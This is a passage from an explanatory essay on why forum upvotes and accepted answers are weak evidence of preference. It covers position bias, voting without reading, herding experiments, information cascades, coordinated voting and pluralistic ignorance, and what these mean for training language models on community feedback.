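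In the model, repeated viewing counts as better evidence that she likes the cooking show at all, not as evidence that she likes it ten times as much as the quiz. The zero for the match counts as a weak guess, because she may not have known it was on.

The model's weak guesses can still add up. If a viewer watched one programme once and ignored 999 others, the model would assign a confidence of 41 to her liking that programme and a total confidence of 999 to her not liking the rest. The scheme also suits repeated behaviour better than votes. A member can upvote a reply only once, so r is always 0 or 1, and every upvote gets the same confidence, even one cast out of politeness.

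### Votes and the chance of being seen

Confidence weights don't record why an observation is missing. A reader who never scrolled down to an answer and a reader who disliked it both leave a zero. To separate them, let E mean that a visitor examines an answer and V that she votes for it. Her chance of voting is then

$$P(V) = P(E)\,P(V \mid E) + P(\text{not } E)\,P(V \mid \text{not } E)$$

If nobody votes for an answer without examining it, the last term is zero, and

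$$P(V) = P(E)\,P(V \mid E)$$

The chance that a visitor votes for an answer is the chance that they examine it times the chance that they approve of it once they have examined it. Dividing the share of visitors who vote for the answer by the share who examine it gives the approval rate among those who examine it.

Suppose 1,000 people visit the raspberry thread. The sieve answer is at the top, and the enzyme answer is further down.

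| | Examined by | Approved by, of those | Votes | Votes ÷ examinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sieve (top) | 900 | 30% | 270 | 0.30 |
| Enzyme (lower) | 200 | 60% | 120 | 0.60 |

The sieve answer has more than twice the votes, but readers were twice as likely to approve of the enzyme answer, so the sieve comes first only if answers are sorted by votes rather than approval rate. Confidence weights wouldn't fix this. With α at 40, a version of Hu and colleagues' model that gave each answer a single score for everybody would give the sieve about 0.94 and the enzyme about 0.85, because it would count the 800 people who never saw the enzyme answer as weak evidence against that answer.

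The correction gives votes different weights. Each vote for the sieve counts as 1/0.9, or about 1.1, and each vote for the enzyme counts as 1/0.2, or 5. That makes the result fragile, because a fake account's vote for an answer low on the page also counts as 5. If one visitor in a hundred reads an answer, each vote for it counts as 100.

### What the correction assumes

The correction needs four assumptions.

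- The site knows how many people examined each answer.
- Nobody votes for an answer without examining it.
- Position affects whether people examine an answer, but not what they think of it.
- The people who examine an answer judge it as the others would have.

The number of people who examined each answer can decide which one has the higher approval rate. If 500 people examined the enzyme answer, its 120 votes would give it a rate of 24%, below the sieve answer's. If only 400 did, its rate would be 30%, above the sieve answer's. Public scores don't include these counts, and even the site may record only which answers appeared on a screen.

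A site can get round this by showing the same answer in different positions to randomly chosen visitors. If the sieve gets 270 votes per 1,000 visitors at the top and 60 in the lower position, the top position brings 4.5 times as many votes. Multiplying the enzyme's 120 votes by 4.5 gives 540, again more than the sieve's 270. This method also corrects for trust bias, as long as trust raises every answer's votes by the same factor. Dividing by eye-tracking counts would leave the bias in, because the students in Joachims and colleagues' study looked at the top two results about equally and still favoured the first.

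Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, ran an experiment of this type on Reddit posts. They took screenshots of r/popular, a feed of posts currently doing well across the site, and rotated the same ten posts through different positions. The 585 participants picked up to three posts they would like to read more about and then rated some of them. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut its odds of selection by about 40%. If a quarter of people would pick a post at the top, about a sixth would pick it lower down. Participants seldom mentioned position as a reason for their choices.

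But position made no significant difference to how relevant, trustworthy or well made they thought a post was. This supports the assumption that position affects attention but not judgment, at least when people stop to judge. It doesn't rule out trust bias, because people may click the top item out of trust and still rate it fairly when asked. Participants were also choosing what to read, not voting, and they had two minutes and only ten posts.

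The assumption about who examines an answer is harder to check. Perhaps the 200 people who scrolled down to the enzyme answer were mostly keen cooks, and only 10% of the other 800 would have approved of it. Overall approval would then be 20% (120 + 80 out of 1,000), and the sieve answer would lead after all. Random placement helps here too, because it shows the answer to impatient readers.

Even when every assumption holds, the correction shows only whether people approved of a post when they read it. On Food52, it could establish that most people who read "I would eat them!" approved of it, but not that they would still approve after learning about heat-resistant toxins. The correction also doesn't remove votes cast out of courtesy, and it covers only visitors to a thread, not members who stayed away.

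### Position on Reddit's popular feed

Chan, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, studied the live r/popular feed. They recorded its top 100 posts every two minutes for about eleven months in 2022 and 2023, then analysed 10,000 of the posts. Because they couldn't move posts themselves, they estimated the effect of position by comparing posts that moved up with posts that had been similar in age, rank, title and comments up to that point but didn't move up.

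Moving up at least one place raised a post's rate of new comments over the next two minutes by about 8%, and moving up at least five places raised it by about 10%. Activity fell sharply below rank 80. Comments also influenced rank, as posts with more than 11 comments in the previous ten minutes had about 11% higher odds of climbing. Engagement therefore helps make a post more visible, which leads to more engagement, apart from any influence that earlier votes have on what people think.

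Chan and colleagues also counted comments that a moderator had removed or that a language model classed as toxic. These made up about 19% of comments on a typical post. When a post rose in rank, they increased by about as much as comments in general did. If acceptance means engagement, insults between commenters count toward a post's acceptance.

The audit was observational, and the researchers say they can't claim true causality, since posts that climb may differ from the others in ways they didn't measure. It also measured the effect of rank on comments, not votes. But the randomised experiment found an effect in the same direction, so it would be hard to argue that a Reddit post's engagement depends only on how much people like it.

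### Voting without reading

The exposure correction assumes that people examine what they vote for. Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017), in *Consumers and Curators*, tested this assumption with a browser extension that recorded the Reddit clicks and votes of 309 people who agreed to install it, from August 2015 to July 2016. Participants voted on 41,540 posts. In 30,421 cases (73%), they had opened neither the post's content nor its comments before voting.

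Almost a third of those who voted looked at the content or comments less than 20% of the time, while about 17% did so at least 80% of the time. Participants were about four times as likely to interact with the top post in a list as with the tenth.

"Examined" can therefore mean seeing the headline or opening the post, and the correction gives different answers for each. Imagine that 800 people see a post's headline, 100 of them open it, and it gets 200 votes. If 73% of the votes come from people who didn't open it, 146 are for the headline and 54 are from readers. Dividing the 200 votes by the 100 readers gives an approval rate of 200%, which is impossible. Dividing by the 800 who saw the headline gives 25%, a sensible figure for the share who liked the headline. Judging the post's quality requires the share of readers who approved, which is 54%, and calculating that requires a log that links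 each vote to what the voter opened.

The 73% figure is limited evidence about forums like r/AskCulinary. It covers only votes on posts, whose content is often behind a link, whereas the text of a reply is usually next to the vote button. Participants in the study cast more than four times as many votes on comments as on posts. Some may also have read an article elsewhere before they saw it on Reddit. The participants volunteered, the data are a decade old, and Glenski and colleagues warn that a handful of heavy users could skew their totals. The figure therefore doesn't show that three-quarters of Reddit votes are uninformed, but someone who trains a model on popular posts can't assume that the voters had read them.

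### When silence isn't dislike

A vote log also contains few clear signs of dislike. Somebody who reads a good answer and closes the page leaves the same trace as somebody who reads a bad one and closes the page. The problem now matters for chatbots, whose developers can record whether users copy, share or skip a response. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, describe the copying of a response as

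$$Y = Y^* \cdot T$$

where Y* is 1 if the user likes the response, T is 1 if she is disposed to act on her opinion, and Y is 1 if she copies it. This has the same form as the exposure correction, with willingness to act in place of examination.

ImplicitRM's formula allows for four kinds of user, depending on whether they like the response and whether they act on it. Only users who like it and act will copy it. The other three kinds look the same in the data, so ImplicitRM estimates how likely each one is and trains on those probabilities instead of treating every uncopied response as disliked.

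Suppose there is a 60% chance that a user likes a response. In casual conversation, people rarely copy anything, so put the chance of acting at 20%. If she doesn't copy it, the probability that she liked it anyway is

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.8}{1 - 0.6 \times 0.2} \approx 0.55$$

Her silence has hardly changed the estimate. For a factual question that people usually answer by pasting the response into a document, the chance of acting might be 90%, and the same calculation gives about 0.13, so silence is strong evidence of dislike. Similarly, a forum reply with no votes may be a sign of disapproval if regular voters passed it over, but not if nobody votes in that thread.

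Wang and colleagues prove that their training objective is unbiased if the estimated probabilities of the groups are correct, but most of the difficulty is in estimating them correctly. A 12% chance of copying could come from a 60% chance of liking and a 20% chance of acting, or the other way round. The two parts of the objective are also symmetric, so swapping the preference model and the action model would leave the fit unchanged. The copying data alone therefore can't show which model represents preference. That requires further information, such as a separate measure of how often people copy things in each kind of conversation.

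Wang and colleagues simulated copying by taking three datasets of explicit ratings and hiding some of the positive ones according to probabilities they chose. They report that their method recovered the original ratings well and improved the models trained on them. This is a fair test of the statistics, but it doesn't show whether real users' silence works this way. The simulation assumes that nobody copies a response they dislike. Real users might do so to correct it or to show a friend how bad it is.

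### What popular answers have in common

If votes combine attention with approval, the features of popular answers may reflect either. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions from Reddit, Quora and the Chinese question site Zhihu. They sorted each question's answers into four levels by votes, so that answers wouldn't rank highly just because their question drew many voters. A language model scored answers for logic (explicit claims and support), affect (emotional appeal and appeals to values) and expression (how striking and memorable the writing was). Its scores correlated closely with those of human readers on a sample of 100 questions.

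Higher engagement was associated mainly with affect and expression, and slightly negatively with explicit reasoning. When the researchers asked language models to write answers that would get more engagement, the models instead added claims, evidence and step-by-step justification. A predictor trained on those generated answers picked the most popular of four real answers about a quarter of the time, no better than guessing.

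This is not enough to conclude that these communities prefer feeling to argument. Comparing answers within a question removes differences in traffic between questions, but the answer at the top of a page still gets more readers than the one at the bottom. Striking writing may also win votes mainly by getting more people to stop and read. In the 1,000-visitor example, a vivid opening might double the number of people who examine the enzyme answer from 200 to 400. If 60% of them still approved of it, its votes would double from 120 to 240, although readers liked it no more than before. A correction for position alone would wrongly count the extra votes as higher approval.

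Zhang and colleagues treat votes as signals of engagement, not as direct measurements of preference. They also had people compare real answers with generated ones that the researchers had edited to cut excessive explanation. People preferred the edited answers in 67.4% of pairs, even though they more often judged the real ones to be human-written. This is awkward for a method such as DGRO, which trains models towards what is typical of a community, because the answers that sounded more like a member of the site were less often preferred.

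### Accepted answers and top-voted answers

Stack Overflow used to pin the accepted answer to the top of the page, so the asker's choice affected which answer voters saw first. Even so, Ellmann and Schnecke found that another answer outscored the accepted one in nearly a fifth of cases where there was competition.

Joachims and colleagues' results suggest that cases where askers and voters disagreed are more informative than cases where they agreed. When a lower answer overtook the accepted one, voters had to scroll past the accepted answer to reach it, much as a student skips the top result to click the third. But if the top position brought 4.5 times as many votes, as in the raspberry example, an accepted answer would win against any rival with less than 4.5 times its approval rate. So in an unknown number of the cases where askers and voters agreed, people who read both answers would have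 preferred the rival.

The pin can't explain all the agreement. Some votes came before the asker chose, and the asker may have accepted the answer that was already ahead. Askers and voters also sometimes agree because one answer is plainly better.

In 2021, as part of a project on outdated answers, Stack Overflow announced on its discussion site, Meta, that it would stop pinning accepted answers to the top. An asker chooses once, and an answer that solved her problem in 2010 may be bad advice for someone with newer software. The site still marks the accepted answer but now puts the highest-scoring answer first by default. It later added an optional sort order that gives recent votes more weight, which helps with old answers that earned their votes when they were still correct.

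The change gave the advantage of the top position to the voters' current favourite instead of the asker's choice. An answer that takes an early lead now gets the most readers, and its lead may grow for that reason alone. Sorting by votes is therefore no more neutral than pinning was, although it can respond when voters change their minds. The site could measure the effect of the top position by showing tied answers in random order and comparing the votes they receive afterwards.

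Askers and voters would still disagree even after a perfect correction for position. An asker who wants working code and a voter who values background information can read every answer carefully and choose different ones.

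## When repeated acceptance adds evidence

Gerard and Volkova's assumption is about responses that a community *repeatedly* accepts, so the 340th upvote for a reply should add evidence beyond the first. It does if each voter judged the reply independently, because even a slight tendency to judge well then makes a large majority very reliable. But if voters followed one another, hundreds of upvotes can provide little more evidence than the first two.

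### Many judges and many trials

The classic argument for trusting numbers comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, his theorem is about majority votes between two options, and it assumes that the voters are competent and independent. In the simplest version, each voter is right with the same probability p, which is above one half, and one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. For an odd number of voters n, the majority is right with probability

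$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If three voters are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. This rises to 75.3% with 11 voters and 97.9% with 101. As a rough check on the last figure, an average of 60.6 of the 101 voters are right, with a standard deviation of √(101 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 4.9. The majority is wrong only when the number of voters who are right is at least about two standard deviations below average, which happens about 2% of the time.

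Condorcet's voters were trying to establish a fact, such as whether a defendant is guilty. For a forum, the fact could be which of two replies most members would prefer if they read both. If 55% would prefer the enzyme reply, a member picked at random prefers it with probability 0.55, and the majority in a random sample of 101 members favours it about 84% of the time. Applied this way, the theorem reduces to the familiar point that a reasonably large random sample usually reflects the population.

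Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that Condorcet's two premises, that voters are independent and that they are competent, are in fundamental tension. Suppose each member is right 70% of the time on four cooking questions in five, but only 20% of the time on the rest, which involve myths that most cooks believe. On average, members are right 60% of the time, as before. But a majority vote among 101 members gets nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the myths wrong, so it is right about 80% of the time, and adding more members can't improve on that. Members are competent on average across all the questions, but their errors are correlated because the myths mislead most of them. Their errors are independent only when each question is considered separately, and then members aren't competent on the myths.

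David Hume made a related argument about art in his 1757 essay "Of the Standard of Taste". Authority or prejudice can make a bad poet fashionable for a while, he wrote, but Homer had pleased Athens and Rome two thousand years earlier and still had admirers in Paris and London. Every age and country has its own fashions, so a work admired in many of them has been judged well many separate times. Hume also gave more weight to practiced, unprejudiced critics who had compared many works, which is roughly Condorcet's requirement of competence.

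By the same reasoning, ten threads years apart, with different readers, would give the enzyme advice more support than ten times as many upvotes in one thread. This is probably the best argument for acceptance density, which pools replies from many earlier threads. But the trials may be less independent than they look. Schools taught Homer partly because earlier generations had admired him, and forum regulars repeat advice that they have seen others receive well.

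### How a crowd can follow two people

Following others is often sensible. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* (2025) gives the example of choosing a busy restaurant in an unfamiliar city, where the other diners probably know more than you do. In 1992, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed that this reasoning can leave a crowd knowing very little. In their model of an information cascade, people take turns choosing between two options. Each person has a private signal about which option is better and sees what earlier people chose, but not their signals.

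Suppose cooks arrive one by one, and each endorses either the enzyme or the sieve. The enzyme is better, each cook's signal is right 60% of the time, and a cook who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

1. The first cook has only her own signal, so she follows it.
2. The second cook can work out the first cook's signal from her choice. If his own signal agrees, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel out and he tosses a coin.
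3. If the first two choices differ, they cancel out, and the third cook is in the same position as the first. If both chose the sieve, she chooses it too, even if her signal favours the enzyme. Her signal cancels the first cook's, and the second cook's choice still points weakly towards the sieve.
4. The fourth cook knows that the third would have chosen the sieve whatever her signal was. He learns nothing from her choice, so he faces the same decision as she did and also chooses the sieve. So does everybody after him.

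After two cooks, there are three possibilities:

- Both chose the enzyme: 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.4 × ½) = 0.48
- Both chose the sieve: 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.6 × ½) = 0.28
- They chose differently, and the process starts again: 0.24

If W is the probability that the crowd ends up with the sieve, then

$$W = 0.28 + 0.24\,W, \qquad\text{so}\qquad W = \frac{0.28}{0.76} \approx 0.37$$

The crowd therefore settles on the worse method in about 37% of runs and the better one in about 63%. A cook working alone would choose the better one 60% of the time, so the crowd does only about three percentage points better, however many cooks take part. After ten cooks, fewer than one run in a thousand is still undecided (0.24⁵).

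An observer who starts with no view and sees a thousand cooks in a row endorse the enzyme should be about 63% confident that it's better, the same as after the first two. If 101 cooks instead chose without seeing one another's choices and split 61 to 40 for the enzyme, each vote for it would multiply the odds that it's better by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each vote against it would divide them by 1.5. The lead of 21 votes would make the odds about 5,000 to 1, so the divided vote would be much better evidence than the thousand unanimous endorsements.

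Cascades are also fragile, because so little information supports them. After two cooks choose the sieve, the odds in its favour are only 12 to 7. A professional whose signals are right 70% of the time will go against the crowd if her own signal favours the enzyme, because that signal gives odds of 7 to 3 for the enzyme, which outweigh the 12 to 7 for the sieve.

Forum voters aren't much like these cooks, because they can abstain or upvote both replies. Somebody who upvotes a reply because she enjoyed it also doesn't need to work out what earlier voters knew. The model shows that a large majority can carry very little information, but measuring how much voters influence one another requires experiments.

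### One random vote

In an ordinary thread, a reply with early votes may gain more because its high score attracts them, or because the reply is good. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, separated these explanations by adding votes at random to comments on a news site similar to Reddit. Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep* reports the figures. Of 101,281 comments posted between December 2010 and May 2011, 4,049 got an upvote as soon as they appeared, 1,942 got a downvote, and the other 95,290 got neither. Users then cast 308,515 further ratings.

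The random upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to rate the comment positively, and final scores were 25% higher on average. Comments with a random downvote drew more downvotes but even more upvotes, according to *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, and the net effect wasn't statistically significant. Users seem to have corrected unfair downvotes but not unearned upvotes. A comment with 50 points may therefore be ahead of one with 40 only because someone happened to upvote it early.

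MIT News reports that upvotes led to herding in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, fun or general news. We therefore can't assume that upvotes would lead to herding in a cooking forum.

On this site, newer comments came first whatever their score, so a higher position on the page didn't cause the extra votes. The random votes led more people to vote. But Taylor explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that he and his co-authors found that the share of upvotes changed within groups of users, and found little evidence that the random votes drew in different kinds of people. They concluded that changes of opinion explained at least part of the effect.

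Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar experiment on Reddit itself, where votes do affect position. Between September 2013 and January 2014, their program gave random upvotes and downvotes to posts and comments after a delay of up to an hour. Four days later, they recorded the scores, excluding their own votes. Posts given a random upvote scored 11% higher on average and were 24.6% more likely than untreated posts to reach a score of 2,000. This time users didn't correct the downvotes, which lowered average scores by 5% for posts and 37% for comments.

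The two experiments may have found different effects of downvotes because the sites sort comments differently. A downvoted comment on the first site stayed where readers could see it and object. On Reddit it could drop below other comments, and long threads show only the top 200 by default. Glenski and Weninger also attribute the effect on posts largely to visibility, although they didn't measure how many people saw each post.

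I put less weight on their results for comments. The program was supposed to give each comment an equal chance of an upvote, a downvote or no vote, but 35,704 comments got upvotes and 28,952 got no vote. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large. If comments went missing from some groups more than others, the groups may not be comparable.

A newer experiment found no herding in votes. Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026), in *Good Question!*, gave one or two anonymous upvotes to randomly chosen Stack Overflow questions between June and October 2022 and analysed 22,856 questions, treated and untreated. Over four weeks, the treated questions gained an average of 0.009 fewer votes from other users than the untreated ones, a difference well within chance. But another table in the paper shows treated questions with about 0.22 more votes. The researchers' own votes can't account for this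 gap, because they would have added at least one vote to every treated question. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

| Experiment | Items | Effect of a random upvote on score | Effect of a random downvote on score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on a news site (Muchnik and colleagues) | 101,281 | +25% | Not significant |
| Reddit posts (Glenski and Weninger) | 93,019 | +11% | −5% |
| Reddit comments (Glenski and Weninger) | 96,486 | Average not significantly different | −37% |
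| Stack Overflow questions (Wachs and colleagues) | 22,856 | No further votes, with conflicting figures | Not tested |

Even if the Stack Overflow upvotes brought no further votes, they brought other kinds of acceptance. About 56% of questions without an experimental upvote received a new answer within four weeks, and an upvote raised that by about nine percentage points. Anyone who counted replies as acceptance would conclude that the community liked the upvoted questions better, although the researchers had picked them at random. The people who asked those questions also became more active: within four weeks, 18.4% of them had answered somebody else's question, compared with 16.3% of askers who didn't receive an experimental upvote. Early luck can therefore affect who keeps posting and, as a result, which replies count as typical of the community.

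Language models can't yet replace people in this kind of experiment. In *Bias Cascade* (2026), twelve simulated readers voted in turn on a comment about longer library hours. All twelve upvoted it whether its starting score was positive, neutral or negative, although the model had information that an early upvote should attract more.

### The same songs in eight worlds

A random vote shows the effect of that one vote, but not how differently the whole thread could have turned out. Measuring that would require running the thread from the start several times. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did this with music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and showed them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants could listen to a song, rate it and then choose whether to download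 it.

One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly divided the other participants into eight "worlds" and also showed them how many times people in their own world had downloaded each song. Each world began with no downloads. The researchers used the first group's downloads to measure quality, because those downloads show what people from this population chose without knowing what others had chosen.

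In all eight worlds, downloads were more unequal than in the group without counts. A song's share of downloads also varied more between worlds than between random halves of that group. In a second experiment, the researchers listed the songs in order of downloads, and both effects became stronger. The best songs rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well, but almost any other result was possible.

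So quality still mattered, and a song that topped the chart in one world was unlikely to be among the worst. This suggests that forum votes can separate an excellent reply from a terrible one but may order two decent replies largely by luck. Many of the reply pairs used in training consist of two decent replies.

As participants learned more about one another's choices, they seemed to agree more within each world, while the worlds differed more from one another. A lopsided result is therefore poor evidence of strong agreement when people can see the score. The score ratios Gerard and Volkova used to measure agreement have this problem.

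In a follow-up with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts (2008, *Leading the Herd Astray*) reversed the songs' popularity ranking. The false popularity became real over time for most songs, but not for the market as a whole.

Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, reanalysed the data and concluded that download counts affected which songs participants listened to, but not whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it. If so, dividing downloads by listens would recover much of what people independently thought, just as dividing votes by readers corrects for an answer's position. This correction wouldn't be enough on the news site, where the displayed score seems to have changed people's opinions as well as their attention.

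### Whether more voters wash out early influence

One might hope that the effect of early votes fades as a crowd grows. Kontalexi, Gelastopoulos and Analytis (2025), in *Social Influence Distorts Ratings in Online Interfaces*, examined this with a mathematical model of ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. Each person's rating is a mixture of her private opinion r and the average she sees, with weight λ on the average. If λ doesn't depend on the average, then over time the average rating approaches

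$$R^* = \mu - \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\lambda, r)}{1 - \mathbb{E}[\lambda]}$$

where μ is the average private opinion. Cov(λ, r) is the covariance, which is positive if people with higher opinions tend to be more easily influenced and negative if they tend to be less so. If the two are unrelated, it is zero, and the ratings eventually correct themselves however strongly people influence one another.

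Suppose half the members privately rate a reply at 1 and half at 0.5, so the private average μ is 0.75. If everyone puts a weight λ of 0.5 on the average they see, the ratings settle at 0.75. But if the enthusiasts have firm opinions (λ = 0.2) and the lukewarm members mostly go along with others (λ = 0.8), the covariance between λ and the private ratings is −0.075, and the ratings settle at 0.75 + 0.075/0.5 = 0.90. More raters would bring the average closer to 0.90 rather than 0.75. A rival reply whose readers privately rate it 0.80 could then rank lower, if its ratings have no such distortion.

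If people's openness to influence also depends on how far the average is from their own opinion, there can be two stable outcomes, and a few early raters may decide which one the crowd reaches. The model isn't supported by new data, so it doesn't show how often any of this happens. It does explain why ratings can recover where a cascade wouldn't, because someone who moves her rating halfway towards the average still reveals something about her own opinion, while a cook in a cascade reveals nothing.

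### Votes cast together

People can also coordinate their votes deliberately. Glenski and Weninger describe brigading, in which a large group agrees to vote a post up or down, and vote nudging, in which someone asks a few friends to upvote a new post to give it a good start. Some people also downvote posts that compete with their own. If five friends would have upvoted a reply however bad it was, their upvotes are no evidence about the reply, or at most count as one judgment, by the person who asked.

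A fairly small coordinated group can make a majority vote much less reliable. Of 101 independent voters who are each right 60% of the time, about 61 will choose the better reply and 40 the worse one. If 20 coordinated accounts also vote for the worse reply, the better reply's chance of winning falls from 98% to about 51%. This calculation doesn't include any sincere voters who follow the coordinated votes.

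Coordination isn't always hostile. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms and found that 32 had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence what other people saw. Readers on TikTok, for instance, have organised to boost marginalised authors whose books they believe the algorithm suppresses.

Such campaigns can help the people they are meant to help. In Fedorova and colleagues' model, a recommender with limited data learns what the majority likes and gives the minority the same popular items. If enough majority users boost a niche item, the recommender learns the minority's taste, and the minority gets better recommendations. But too large a boost can make the recommender misclassify majority users as members of the minority. The researchers also simulated a campaign on data from Goodreads, a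 book review site. Recommendations improved for the readers it targeted, with little loss of overall accuracy.

A reader in the majority who boosts a niche book may not want to read it herself, just as a forum regular may upvote a newcomer's answer out of duty. Coordinated votes can therefore improve a recommender's suggestions while making its record of individual preferences less accurate.

### Count judgments, not acceptances

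A usable rule is to ask how many independent judgments stand behind a score, rather than how many acceptances it contains. For votes that are all equally correlated, statisticians have a simple formula for this:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Here n is the number of people who voted or decided not to, and ρ is the correlation between any two of their decisions that arises because people influence one another or share errors. n_eff is the number of independent decisions that would estimate the approval rate equally well. With 340 people and a correlation of 0.05, n_eff is about 19. Ten times as many people would raise it only to 19.9, and it can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 20.

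I made up the 0.05, and real votes aren't all equally correlated. But the formula shows why it can be better to look for separate sources of acceptance than for more of it. In practice:

- Ten upvotes from friends who voted on request count as one judgment at most.
- Votes from people who couldn't see the score count nearly in full, unless those people share a mistaken belief.
- A hundred late upvotes for a reply that was already at the top count for much less than a hundred.
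- If different people upvote the same advice in separate threads, each thread adds evidence, as in Hume's argument.

Gerard and Volkova's phrase "repeatedly accepts" doesn't distinguish between these cases. Neither does acceptance density, which would count 50 replies that copy a popular answer the same as 50 replies from cooks who each worked out the method themselves.

### Hidden scores and shuffled replies

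A platform can restore some independence by hiding scores until people have voted. The music experiment is good evidence for this. In its first version, everybody saw the songs in random positions, and the only difference was whether they also saw download counts. Without the counts, success was less unequal and more predictable. Similar groups reached similar results, as one would expect if the results depended more on the songs and less on who arrived first.

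Glenski and Weninger also discuss Wu and Huberman's earlier comparison of two platforms, one that showed previous ratings before people voted and one that hid them until afterwards. Opinions followed regular patterns when ratings were hidden, but ended up either neutral or in a polarised consensus when they were visible. This is weaker evidence than the music experiment because the platforms may have had different kinds of users.

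Reddit can hide a comment's score for a set period after posting, but if the page still sorts comments by score, readers can tell which ones are ahead, and that may influence their votes. A site that wants independent votes should also shuffle the replies. In an experiment by Lerman and Hogg, which Glenski and Weninger describe, random order gave the least biased ratings, while sorting by popularity gave inconsistent results. But random order also showed people a lot of uninteresting material, so a reader looking for an answer may have to search through jokes to find it.

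A site could limit this drawback by asking only some visitors to vote blind. In the cascade example, if the first 101 cooks chose without seeing one another's choices, their majority would be right about 98% of the time, instead of 63%. Everyone after them could then use the result. The site would rank replies by the blind votes alone, so that later votes couldn't add to an early lead.

Large sites could also copy the eight worlds by dividing visitors at random into eight groups, showing each group only its own scores, and comparing the results. Members could influence one another within a group, but each group would still be a separate trial. If two replies were equally good, the same one would lead in all eight groups less than 1% of the time (2 × 0.5⁸), leaving ties aside. A small forum would struggle to do this because it might have only a handful of voters in each group.

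## Norms that members follow without preferring them

In a survey of college students that Daniel Katz and Floyd Allport published in 1931, most white fraternity members said privately that they did not object to admitting students from racial minorities, yet they consistently voted to keep those students out. Miller (2023), in *A century of pluralistic ignorance*, attributes the votes to a mistaken belief among members who favoured admission that they were in the minority. Hiding the vote count until the end wouldn't have helped, because these members thought they knew what the others wanted before anybody voted. A community can therefore accept something for years although most of its members would prefer something else.

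### What people do and what they approve of

A descriptive norm is what members of a group commonly do, and an injunctive norm is what they approve of. Robert Cialdini and colleagues (2006), in *Managing Social Norms for Persuasive Impact*, compared the two in Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park, where visitors pocket fossilised wood. The researchers left marked pieces along several paths and put up different signs. One sign said that many past visitors had taken wood and so changed the forest. Another asked visitors not to take any. Visitors stole 7.92% of the marked pieces when they saw the first sign and 1.67% when they saw the second. The first sign was meant to discourage theft, but it also told visitors that theft was common.

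Replies on a forum are mainly evidence of a descriptive norm, whereas an upvote at least nominally expresses approval. Gerard and Volkova write that responses in dense regions are "more consistent with community norms", but they don't say which kind of norm they mean. Density is calculated from what members post, so it measures the descriptive kind.

People easily move from believing that a behaviour is common to believing that others approve of it. Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024) report six studies with 2,671 participants in *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*. When participants were told how common various behaviours were, they changed both their beliefs about what others approve of and their own moral judgments. A newcomer to a cooking forum who sees homemade stock recommended in every answer may likewise conclude that the regulars look down on stock cubes,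 and recommend homemade stock herself, which gives the next newcomer one more example to learn from.

### Preferences that depend on other people

In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm as a rule that people prefer to follow on condition that they believe most people in their group follow it and most think they ought to. Someone who carries an umbrella because it's raining isn't following a social norm, since she would carry it whatever anyone else did.

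On this account, a member's compliance with a norm does not show whether she likes what it prescribes. A member who recommends homemade stock may love it, or she may use cubes at home and recommend homemade stock only because she expects the others to sneer at anything else. She really does prefer to comply in both cases, but in the second she would lose that preference if she stopped expecting them to sneer.

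As a simplified model, let b be how much she would rather recommend the cube, q the share of members she thinks would disapprove, and s how much she would mind if all of them did. She recommends homemade stock if

$$s \times q > b$$

With s = 1 and b = 0.5, she complies if she thinks 80% would disapprove, but not if she thinks 20% would. Her taste in stock is the same either way. An archive of her replies doesn't include q, the share she thinks would disapprove, so a researcher can't tell from the archive whether she dislikes cubes or overestimates how many other people do.

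### Drinking at Princeton

In pluralistic ignorance, members of a group systematically misjudge one another's attitudes. In *Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus* (1993), Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller asked 132 Princeton undergraduates to rate, from 1 to 11, how comfortable they were with students' drinking habits and how comfortable the average student was. On average, they rated their own comfort at 5.33 and the average student's at 7.04. Since the sample should have been about as comfortable as the average student, the students as a group overestimated their peers' comfort, unless they understated their own to look sensible.

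Prentice and Miller also questioned students twice during a term. Men's own attitudes moved towards what they mistakenly believed to be the norm, but women's didn't. More people can therefore come to like a norm that few liked at first, and a survey at the end of the term would count them as sincere supporters.

Schroeder and Prentice (1998), in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, then tried to correct the mistake. Some new students discussed pluralistic ignorance, while others discussed how individuals make decisions about drinking. Four to six months later, the first group reported drinking less. This makes it less likely that the original gap came only from students trying to look sensible, although the drinking figures are self-reported too.

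### Women's work in Saudi Arabia

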